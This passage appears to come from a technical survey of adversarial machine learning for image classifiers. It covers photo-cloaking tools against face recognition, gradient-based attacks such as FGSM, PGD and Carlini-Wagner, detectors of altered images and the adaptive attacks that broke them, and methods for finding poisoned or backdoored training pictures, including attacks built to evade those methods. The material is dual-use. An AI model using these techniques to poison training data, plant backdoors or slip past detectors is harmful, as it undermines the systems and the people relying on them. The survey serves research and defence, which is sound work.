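Fawkes, a program that Shan and colleagues released in 2020, brought this kind of poisoning to the public, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. A user perturbs their photographs before posting them, so that a face recogniser which scrapes them associates the user with the wrong features. An ordinary photograph from a security camera should then fail to match. (Nightshade, a later tool, lets artists poison image generators in protest.)

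Users have a reasonable case for perturbing their photos. Companies have scraped billions of face pictures without asking, and people can control what they post, even though they cannot control what a camera sees later. Each person also needs to protect only their own class. The perturbations work against some systems. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on a recogniser with no defences against them. Its error rate was 55 to 77 per cent for protected users and 8 per cent for unprotected ones.

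They object that a user has to choose the perturbation before posting the picture and cannot change it after someone has copied it, whereas the company can train a new model years later. A person's face changes slowly, so the old pictures remain useful. The company can therefore use adversarial training, compression or purification to counter a perturbation that is already fixed.

A company can run the public tool on other people's photographs and train its recogniser to treat the altered and original versions alike. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. They also trained a detector that found altered pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall, so using the tool could draw attention to the person using it.

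The company can also wait for a better model. The updated Fawkes of April 2021 gave a 100 per cent error rate on the recogniser it was designed against, but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP adapted to faces. Switching to the Fawkes update did not help people who had already posted pictures. When half of a user's photographs had the old Fawkes noise and half had the new, the error rate on the recogniser that the update targeted fell to 6 per cent.

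These experiments are slightly less direct evidence about future models than they seem, because MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. They mainly show that the tools fail against models they were not designed for. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used tidy celebrity datasets with one protected user at a time. I still find the objection convincing, because the user's old pictures have to work against every model the company tries.

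The objection matters most for people who would otherwise keep their photographs offline, since the tool may lead them to post pictures that a later model can recognise. People who would post them anyway may still gain temporary protection from companies that take no countermeasures, but only if every available picture of them is altered. In the experiments, a single unprotected photograph greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have unprotected photographs online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore argue for laws restricting face recognition.

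## Images altered at prediction time, and tests for them

To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters an image shown to the trained classifier and leaves the training data alone. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so the attacker avoids the nested optimisation that makes poisoning laborious. They use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label or lower it for a label they prefer, keeping every change within the bound $\varepsilon$.

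### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(F(x,\theta),y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so almost every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon$ set to a quarter of the pixel range, FGSM made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

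One long step can miss if the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(F(x^t,\theta),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The attack usually starts at a random point within this bound. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended at quite different perturbations but nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

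Their adversarial training results show how much the extra steps matter. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with a bound of 8, and it classified 87.3 per cent of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent against FGSM, 50.0 per cent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent against twenty, so a defender who tested only with FGSM would have overestimated the network's resistance by about ten points.

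A third standard attack looks for the smallest change that works, instead of the greatest damage within a fixed bound. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, minimise

$$\|x'-x\|^2+c\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(x'),$$

where $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is small once the classifier gives the attacker's label, and the algorithm searches for the best value of $c$. The length of the change then measures how hard a classifier is to fool.

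### Why small changes add up

The advantage of aligned changes over random ones, described earlier, is easiest to see in a linear classifier with specific numbers. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "dog". The attacker may change each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. If every change has the sign that lowers the score, the score falls by

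$$3072\times0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx0.96 .$$

If the signs are random, the typical shift is only

$$\sqrt{3072}\times0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx0.017 .$$

The aligned changes lower a dog picture's score from 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier no longer labels it "dog". Random changes of the same size would have to shift the score by almost 30 times their typical amount to change the label. This gap widens with resolution, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number.

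Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. One of their experiments fits the contrast between aligned and random changes. A network trained on pictures with random noise still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4 per cent misclassified by a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9 per cent.

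The linear account is too simple for deep networks, because many are linear only within small regions of the space of pictures, with different weights in each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above still holds, but this finding helps explain why attacks work better when they recompute the gradient.

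An attacker who cannot edit the image file can print a computed pattern and place it in front of the camera, for instance as a patch beside an object. The patch is visible, so its changes to the pixels don't have to be small, but it has to work from various angles and in different light. It can look like a physical backdoor trigger but does not depend on poisoned training data.

### Comparing predictions before and after a small change

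Many attacks succeed even against classifiers that have had adversarial training, so some defenders try to detect altered images and reject them. Many detectors check whether the classifier's prediction stays the same after a small change to the image, such as rounding its colour values. A classifier should still recognise an ordinary photograph of a truck after this change, but a precisely computed perturbation may stop working.

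Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on this idea (this is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who tested targeted poisoning). It simplifies the picture in several ways $q_1,q_2,\dots$ and compares the classifier's list of class probabilities $p$ before and after:

$$s(x)=\max_j\ \big\|p(x)-p(q_j(x))\big\|_1 .$$

The score is 0 if simplifying the image leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, and 2 if it moves the classifier from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another. One simplification reduces the number of shades per colour, for example from 256 to 32. On MNIST, it leaves only black and white, so adding 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.1 has no effect. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes large changes to isolated pixels. A third averages similar patches from different parts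 of the image.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean pictures, allowing at most 5 per cent of them to exceed it. They tested the detector on separate clean pictures and on successful adversarial examples from up to eleven attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

| Dataset | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
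| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds for the two colour datasets are high because squeezing sometimes changes the prediction for a clean picture almost completely. The detection rates also depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks were variants of Carlini and Wagner's, and on CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98 per cent of those. It caught only 20.8 per cent of FGSM examples and 55 per cent of those from a repeated version of FGSM, even though the attacker was unaware of the detector. The repeated version is PGD, the attack most later researchers use, without the random start. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make changes too large for squeezing to remove.

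Lowering the false positive rate also makes the detector miss more adversarial examples. When Xu and colleagues lowered the rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.3 per cent, the detector found 61.9 per cent of the successful adversarial examples, down from 84.5 per cent.

### Looking at neighbours or rebuilding the picture

Another kind of detector asks whether a picture's features lie where pictures of its predicted class usually lie. Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds up the closeness of the picture $x$ to the training pictures $X_t$ of the class $t$ that the classifier predicts:

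$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

As before, $\phi$ gives the features, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The detector flags images with a low $K$. Related methods measure the distance to the few nearest neighbours, or the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the class average adjusted for how widely the class spreads in each direction.

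When Carlini and Wagner tested kernel density on CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they were made from. A threshold on low density therefore cannot work there, even against an attacker who has not tried to evade it. On MNIST, the method did detect attacks by attackers who did not know about it.

Detectors can also rebuild the picture and flag it if the rebuilt version gets a different prediction or differs too much from the original. MagNet, published in 2017, rebuilds pictures with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore clean pictures. A diffusion model can also be used, as in the purification of unlearnable examples. At matched false positive rates, Xu and colleagues found that MagNet detected 95.6 per cent of successful attacks on MNIST, compared with 78.8 per cent for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, MagNet detected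 only 50.5 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent for feature squeezing.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three detectors that rebuild a picture with a diffusion model to tell whether it is a real photograph or AI-generated, a task related to detecting adversarial examples. All three worked reliably on pictures from four generators until an attacker ran 100 steps of PGD against the detector itself, with a bound of 8, which cut their accuracy to nearly zero. This attacker had only the detector to fool, whereas an adversarial example must also fool a classifier. Even so, the result shows that rebuilding a picture with a diffusion model does not by itself protect a detector.

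### Attackers who know about the detector

All the detection rates for classifiers so far were measured against attacks that ignored the detector. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat a particular defence, should begin only after the defender has fully specified that defence. If the defender then changes it, the test has to start again, much as a researcher should not keep adjusting a model to the same test set.

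Carlini and Wagner ran adaptive attacks on ten detectors from seven recent papers. They included each detector in the attacker's objective, so the attack searched for an image that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector's check. All ten detectors failed. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets. The table gives a selection. "Extra change" compares the length of the perturbation with the length needed against an unprotected classifier.

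| Check | Dataset | Attacker unaware of it | Extra change by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered pictures | MNIST | 98.5% detected | about 10% |
| Network that reads the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | 34% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | detects the attack | 86% |
| Blurring | MNIST | undoes 80% of attacks | none |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | about five times the length |

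Several detectors had looked good only because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. The one that reads the inner layers caught 99 per cent of FGSM examples, but it performed too poorly against Carlini and Wagner's attack to be useful in practice (see table). Another relied on a statistical difference between clean and altered digits. That difference arose because the attacks had added faint noise to MNIST's blank borders, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10.

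Keeping the detector's weights secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute for the detector with an extra class, using the half of the data that the defender had not used. Images altered to fool the substitute also fooled the real model 98 per cent of the time, and the changes had to be only 4 per cent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model.

The dropout check was the hardest to evade. It runs the classifier about 30 times on the same picture, switching off different random neurons each time, and flags the picture if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the check still caught 60 per cent of the pictures. A second attack, with a better objective, succeeded 98 per cent of the time. They considered this the only detector they had not completely broken, because the attacker has to find a picture that fools many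 slightly different networks at once. On CIFAR-10, evading the check increased the length of the change fivefold, but people still could not see the altered pixels, so the increase was not much of an obstacle.

Feature squeezing has a more disputed record. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an informed attacker can defeat it, with a success rate of 100 per cent against an early version on MNIST. Xu and colleagues ran the same attack against their final version, which had a much lower threshold, and it succeeded 68 per cent of the time. When they limited each pixel change to 0.3, a common bound on MNIST, the rate fell to 1 per cent. They also randomised the cutoff between black and white, which reduced the rate without that limit from 68 to 17 per cent, but an attacker who planned for several cutoffs raised it to 46.5 per cent.

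These results are respectable, but they come from a single attack, taken from other work, on the easiest dataset. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings of existing attacks easily evaded the joint detector with minimal visual distortion.

### Detectors whose designers had run adaptive tests

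By 2020 nearly every published defence came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and circumvented all of them using existing techniques. In their own tests, the defences' designers had mostly either reused attacks built for other defences or optimised a quantity that did not correspond to a successful attack.

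One of the detectors adds random noise to the picture and watches the class scores $z$. If the classifier predicts class $y$, the detector computes for every other class $i$ how much that class gains on average:

$$\bar\Delta_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big)-\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big)\Big].$$

The detector rejects the picture if any gain exceeds a threshold. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that reduced the rate to zero, which is lower than the detector's false positive rate on clean pictures. One configuration detected none of the attacks, even though it required the defender to evaluate thousands of noisy copies of each picture.

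The detector failed because it looked for side effects of particular attacks. An attack that changes the picture as little as possible leaves it just across the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the prediction. PGD leaves the classifier unusually confident. But an adversarial example can also be made so that its prediction is as confident and stable as that for an ordinary photograph. Tramèr and colleagues also circumvented another of the thirteen defences, which combined a noise check with a test for excessive confidence.

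A defence can also appear strong because the attacker's search breaks down, a problem known as gradient masking. One of the thirteen defences makes the classifier's loss jump as the pixels change, so the attacker can't rely on the gradient. Its designers reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many nearby points, accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

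The detector that remained most resistant uses a separate network for each class, trained on adversarial examples from the other classes. When it was set to reject 5 per cent of clean pictures, its designers' own attack failed on 30 per cent of pictures if a separate classifier made the predictions, and on 55 per cent if the detectors chose the class. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the detector to withstand their attacks, but they reduced these figures to 11 and 37 per cent. More steps and restarts lowered them by only about one more point, so some of the resistance seems real. But the method requires a network for every class and rejects some clean pictures, and ordinary adversarial training resists attacks better.

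This may reflect a more general limit, since a proof links detecting adversarial examples to classifying them correctly. Consistency checks for backdoor triggers are somewhat different, because the defender is looking for a rule that the model has learned.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that works with models like CLIP. It compares the picture with a fixed set of general phrases, separate from the class names. It then checks whether the pattern of matches is typical of clean pictures, whether related phrases get similar scores, and whether the pattern survives slight changes to the picture. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that it does better than detectors based on distances in feature space and keeps much of its performance on types of attack it wasn't trained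 on. In their main threat model, the attacker has full access to the vision-language model but aims only to change its prediction.

*FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each picture to 51 numbers that describe its frequencies, edges and textures, and feeds them to a simple classifier. The evaluation covers FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and a ready-made collection of adversarial pictures. Good results on such a list show that the detector generalises across known attacks, which is useful against careless attackers. They provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who optimises against those 51 numbers.

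Other groups do include the detector in the attack. *USAD* (2026), a statistical test, gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector, and the attacker tries to raise the classification loss while keeping the detection statistic low. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, also tests it with attacks that target both. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends that evaluations attack each detector directly, check that the changes stay within the bound and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector does not look strong only because the attack was weak. These standards are sensible, but the designers whose work Tramèr and colleagues re-tested had mostly run adaptive attacks too, so a favourable result still needs independent confirmation.

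An attacker who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its answers often has to submit many near-copies to find a perturbation that works. Another approach, stateful detection, stores past queries and looks for such series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS still got past its detector, but only by adding a substantial amount of noise. If this claim by the detector's own designers holds up, the attacker can no longer keep the change inconspicuous. The operator, however, has to store and compare everyone's queries. The method also cannot detect an attacker who searches on a private copy or a surrogate and submits only the finished picture.

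Even a detector that works raises false alarms. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 2 per cent, stricter than the 5 per cent used in many earlier papers, and tests on equal numbers of clean and altered pictures. If one picture in 1,000 were adversarial, a 2 per cent rate would mean about 20 false alarms for every real attack.

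## Finding altered images in the training set

A defender who checks a training set can compare thousands of pictures with the same label, which a detector for single adversarial examples cannot do. In most methods, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, computes the features of every training picture, gives each picture a suspicion score, deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Each method bases its score on a different sign of poisoning and fails against poisons that don't show that sign.

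### The direction in which a class is stretched

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) covers backdoors with changed labels. If an attacker stamps a trigger on pictures of airplanes and labels them "bird", the pictures with that label form two groups: many real birds and a few stamped airplanes. The trigger predicts the label so reliably that training amplifies it in the classifier's features, which separates the airplanes from the birds.

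Let $\phi(x_i)$ be the features of the $i$-th picture in a class and $\bar\phi$ the class average. The method subtracts the average from every picture's features and finds the unit vector $v$ along which the results vary most, called the top singular vector. Each picture's score is its squared distance from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring pictures from every class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrains from random weights. This requires no trusted clean pictures, but the defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures.

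The vector $v$ tends to point towards the poisons because they stretch the class. Let $\rho$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the average features of clean and poisoned pictures. The covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary in each direction, is then

$$\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\rho(1-\rho)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

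The last term adds variance only along the line between the two averages. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean pictures and 500 poisons, each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the averages are 9 units apart. The last term adds 6.7, which raises the variance along that line to 7.7, while the variance in every perpendicular direction stays at 1. On average, clean pictures then score 1.7 and poisons score 68.

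With only 50 poisons at the same distance, the last term adds 0.8. If the real birds had a variance of 2 in some other direction (perhaps because some are flying and others swimming), $v$ would point in that direction instead. The defender would then delete unusual birds and keep the airplanes.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if $\|\Delta\|^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\rho$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. With $\sigma=1$, the averages must be at least 7.7 units apart if a tenth of the class is poisoned, and 24.5 units apart if a hundredth is. Even then, the proof guarantees only that some threshold has less than a fraction $\rho$ of the clean pictures above it and less than a fraction $\rho$ of the poisons below it. About as many clean pictures as poisons could therefore exceed the threshold.

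The method did better in experiments than this bound requires. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 pictures stamped with a trigger (a single pixel, an X or an L) to a CIFAR-10 class. One round of deletion usually left at most a handful of poisoned pictures, and the backdoor stopped working after retraining. In the worst case in their main table, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained. The network had also learned that backdoor least well. It worked 74 per cent of the time before deletion, compared with at least 92 per cent in the cases where no poisoned pictures remained. This fits the explanation that training has to amplify the trigger before the method can find it. The method failed when they applied it to raw pixels instead of features.

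With a limit of 250 poisoned pictures, the published algorithm deletes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of these 3,750 pictures are clean. Accuracy still stayed at 92 to 93 per cent, because CIFAR-10 has plenty of similar pictures.

### Two clusters under one label

A network may classify both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it relies on different features in each case. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), looks for this difference in the last hidden layer. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who blended triggers into faces.) The method reduces each picture's features to ten numbers and splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average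 of its points, and repeats.

K-means produces two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either contains poisoned images. The most reliable test trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. The network should give most real speed-limit signs their existing label, but it should classify stop signs with stickers as "stop" even though they are labelled as speed limits. The defender divides the number of images classified as their existing label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning. In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Another test, which needs less computation, compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes never split more unevenly than 70 to 30, whereas the poisoned images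 usually formed a separate cluster with about 15 per cent of the class.

This method also needs no trusted pictures. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of each class in MNIST, it sorted 99.97 per cent of pictures correctly, while clustering the raw pixels sorted 58.6 per cent correctly. On traffic signs it made no mistakes. It still worked when they combined several digits into one class or took the poisoned pictures from several classes.

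However, the poisons made up between 10 and 33 per cent of the class, and the traffic-sign backdoor did not work at 10 per cent or less. BadNets has worked on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned pictures, or 1.5 per cent of a class. With so few poisons, k-means might well divide the class by some natural difference rather than separate poisoned pictures from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that clean and poisoned pictures separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

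The reclassification test also depends on the poisoned images having wrong labels. A clean-label poison made from a picture of a dog has the label "dog", so a network trained without it will probably still classify it as a dog, and the image will pass the test.

### Correcting for ordinary variation

SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, addresses the problem of natural variation hiding the poisons. It estimates each class's average $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with robust statistics, meaning methods that a small share of extreme points cannot distort much. It then rescales the features:

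$$\tilde\phi(x)=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu\big).$$

After this step, called whitening, clean pictures should have a variance of about 1 in every direction. In the example with 50 poisons, the variance between flying and swimming birds shrinks from 2 to 1, while the variance towards the airplanes stays at about 1.8 and becomes the largest. SPECTRE scores the pictures along the directions in which they still vary too much and removes those with the highest scores. It needs no trusted pictures, but it assumes that the poisons are a minority and shift the features in a consistent direction.

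SPECTRE has had uneven results outside its own paper. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled datasets, which replace a large training set with a few synthetic pictures. SPECTRE separated the poisoned images on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50 per cent, even though the test examined only the attacker's class. Distilled datasets are a special case, so these results are limited evidence about ordinary training sets.

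### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope place altered pictures of dogs near a bird in feature space, where most of their neighbours are labelled "bird". *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes deleting every picture whose label is not the most common one among its $k$ nearest neighbours. The defender does not have to verify any pictures but has to trust the labels of the whole training set. The paper reports that, with a suitable $k$, the method found virtually all poisons from two clean-label attacks and removed few clean pictures.

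Choosing $k$ is difficult because the poisons are also close to one another. If 50 poisons surround the target and $k$ is 20, a poison's neighbours may all be other poisons with the same label. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the method caught every poison once $k$ reached about twice the number of poisons. In one test, the method stopped the attack completely only when $k$ was above 150, and it then removed more than 70 pictures, 45 of them clean.

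A large $k$ does not help if the poisons outnumber the clean pictures in the target's true class, because the attacker's label can then remain the most common one among a poison's neighbors. Most poisons passed the test in that case. The method is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the classes in the training set, for example when a classifier for cats and dogs is shown a photograph of a horse.

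### Training a network to expose the poisons

The methods above rely on ordinary training to separate poisoned pictures from clean ones. Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to force that separation. The defender mixes the suspect data with a small set of clean pictures that have random labels, which makes it hard for the network to learn from ordinary content. These pictures lack the trigger, so they do not weaken its link to the attacker's class. The trained network gets many of the clean pictures in the suspect data wrong but still gives triggered ones the attacker's label. The defender flags the pictures whose assigned labels the network still predicts.

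Pan and colleagues published ASSET in the same year, and it also uses a small clean set. In outline, it trains a network to lower the loss on the clean set and raise it on the whole suspect set. These effects roughly cancel for clean images, since both sets contain similar ones. The clean set has no poisoned images to offset the increase, so these can be identified by their high loss. They report that ASSET was the only detector in their comparison to catch a recent clean-label backdoor attack.

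Both methods assume that the network can learn poisoned pictures by a different rule from clean ones. They also need a set of pictures that contains no poisons. *SAGE* cites earlier tests of five other detectors that also need a clean set, in which performance collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned. In the same work, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 per cent of poisons that had altered features and correct labels.

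Visible patches may be easier to find. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) divide pictures into slices and check how accurately an autoencoder can rebuild them, because they expect it to rebuild an unfamiliar patch badly. The defender can train the autoencoder on unrelated pictures and needs no access to the classifier. *AutoDetect* reports promising results for patches in pictures of military vehicles, but the dataset was small and the task was locating objects, not classifying whole pictures. The method may be much worse at finding a faint perturbation spread across the picture.

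### Poisons that lie among clean pictures

Gradient matching, which aligns the poisons' training gradients with the attacker's, does not have to move the poisons towards the target in feature space. Geiping and colleagues therefore tested whether a defender could detect the poisons as outliers. They poisoned 4 per cent of CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16, filtered the affected class and averaged the results over six runs.

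| Share of the class removed | Poisons removed by the filter | Poisons removed by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 |

Removing a fifth of the class caught only 23 per cent of the 2,000 poisons. This was a hard test for the filter, however, because all the poisons came from one class of 5,000 pictures and made up 40 per cent of it. A filter that removes pictures far from the class average works poorly if the poisons shift that average.

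Later results with a budget of 1 per cent support the same conclusion. *SAGE* tests EPIC, a method that drops pictures with isolated gradients during training. With the same bound of 16, EPIC removed about 20,200 of the 50,000 pictures but only about 60 of the 500 gradient-matched poisons. Removing the same number of pictures at random would have caught about 200. The poisons' gradients were therefore less isolated than those of typical clean pictures.

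Hidden-trigger backdoors also evade outlier detection, because the attacker shifts the poisons' features without making them stand out from their class. Saha and colleagues ran spectral signatures on a class that contained 100 of their poisons. They limited the search to that class and set the method to flag 135 pictures. It found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for one pair. A random selection of 135 pictures would have included about 15 poisons.

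### Attacks that remove the separation on purpose

In 2023 a group that included Qi designed two backdoor attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, to remove the separation between clean and poisoned images in feature space, which these detectors rely on. Hidden triggers and gradient matching were not designed to evade the detectors.

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch both change what the network learns about the trigger in two ways. First, the attacker adds the trigger to some training pictures but leaves their labels correct, so the trigger alone does not reliably indicate the attacker's class and does not dominate the features the network learns. Second, the attacker uses weaker and more varied triggers in training than at prediction time. Adaptive-Blend blends random parts of a pattern into the training pictures and uses the whole pattern at prediction time. Adaptive-Patch spreads several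 small patches across different training pictures and combines them at prediction time.

In the simplified network described earlier, the trigger adds $v$ to the score for the attacker's class. Training on a stamped truck labeled "truck" lowers $v$, while training on one with the attacker's label raises it. If each poisoned training image contains only half the pattern, its score for the attacker's class rises by only half of $v$. That may be too little to move its features far from those of other trucks, but the full pattern can still change the label at prediction time.

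The attacker gets a weaker backdoor and has to place two kinds of altered pictures in the training set. Some of these pictures still have wrong labels, which an inspector could notice. But spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all depend on the separation that these attacks reduce. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering, although they called for further work.

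### Starting from a few known poisons

*SAGE* begins with a small set $G$ of pictures that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. By default this contains two clean pictures from each CIFAR-10 class and two poisons, 22 in all. The defender computes features $z$ with a network trained only on CIFAR-100, so the poisons cannot influence them. The similarity $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature lists. Each remaining picture then gets an estimated probability of being a poison,

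$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{s\,\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{s\,\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)}},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean picture. The learned number $s$ controls how strongly the estimate favours the most similar examples. The defender deletes every picture with an estimate of at least 0.5.

Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to both known poisons, 0.7 to the two clean dogs and 0.2 to the other 18 clean pictures. With $s=13$, its estimated probability of being a poison is 0.78, because the exponential function magnifies the small difference between 0.8 and 0.7. With $s=3.5$, the estimate is only 0.36. The paper gives both values of $s$ for what seems to be the same configuration, so it is unclear which one its detector used.

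The approach assumes that poisons from one attack resemble one another in this separate feature space. They did in the tests on CIFAR-10, where the approach found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average for feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Between 35 and 51 per cent of the pictures it removed were clean. The table shows the results for gradient matching with a bound of 16. Meta-Sift, which tries to select the pictures most likely to be clean, discarded the 1,000 it ranked lowest in this test.

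| Defence | Pictures removed | Poisons among them | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

The number of poisons found is good evidence that a defender can detect gradient matching with features from outside the poisoned training run. The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the success rate fell from 95 to 10 per cent. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although the method had removed less than half a per cent of the pictures. Deletion alone is unlikely to have caused either change, so the defended and undefended networks may have differed in some other way, such as their training settings. Comparing the defended network with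 one trained after random deletions would help to settle this.

*SAGE* also reports tests on clean-label backdoors with 500 poisoned images. Three of the attacks use Wicked Oddities, which keeps a standard trigger but carefully chooses which pictures of the target class to poison. The FLARE detector combines unusual outputs from all hidden layers. The table gives attack success rates after each defence.

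| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked, patch | Wicked, blended | Wicked, stripes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 90–94% |
| Confusion training | 9.9% | 80.7% | 56.8% | 76.1% | 91–95% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% | 93–95% |
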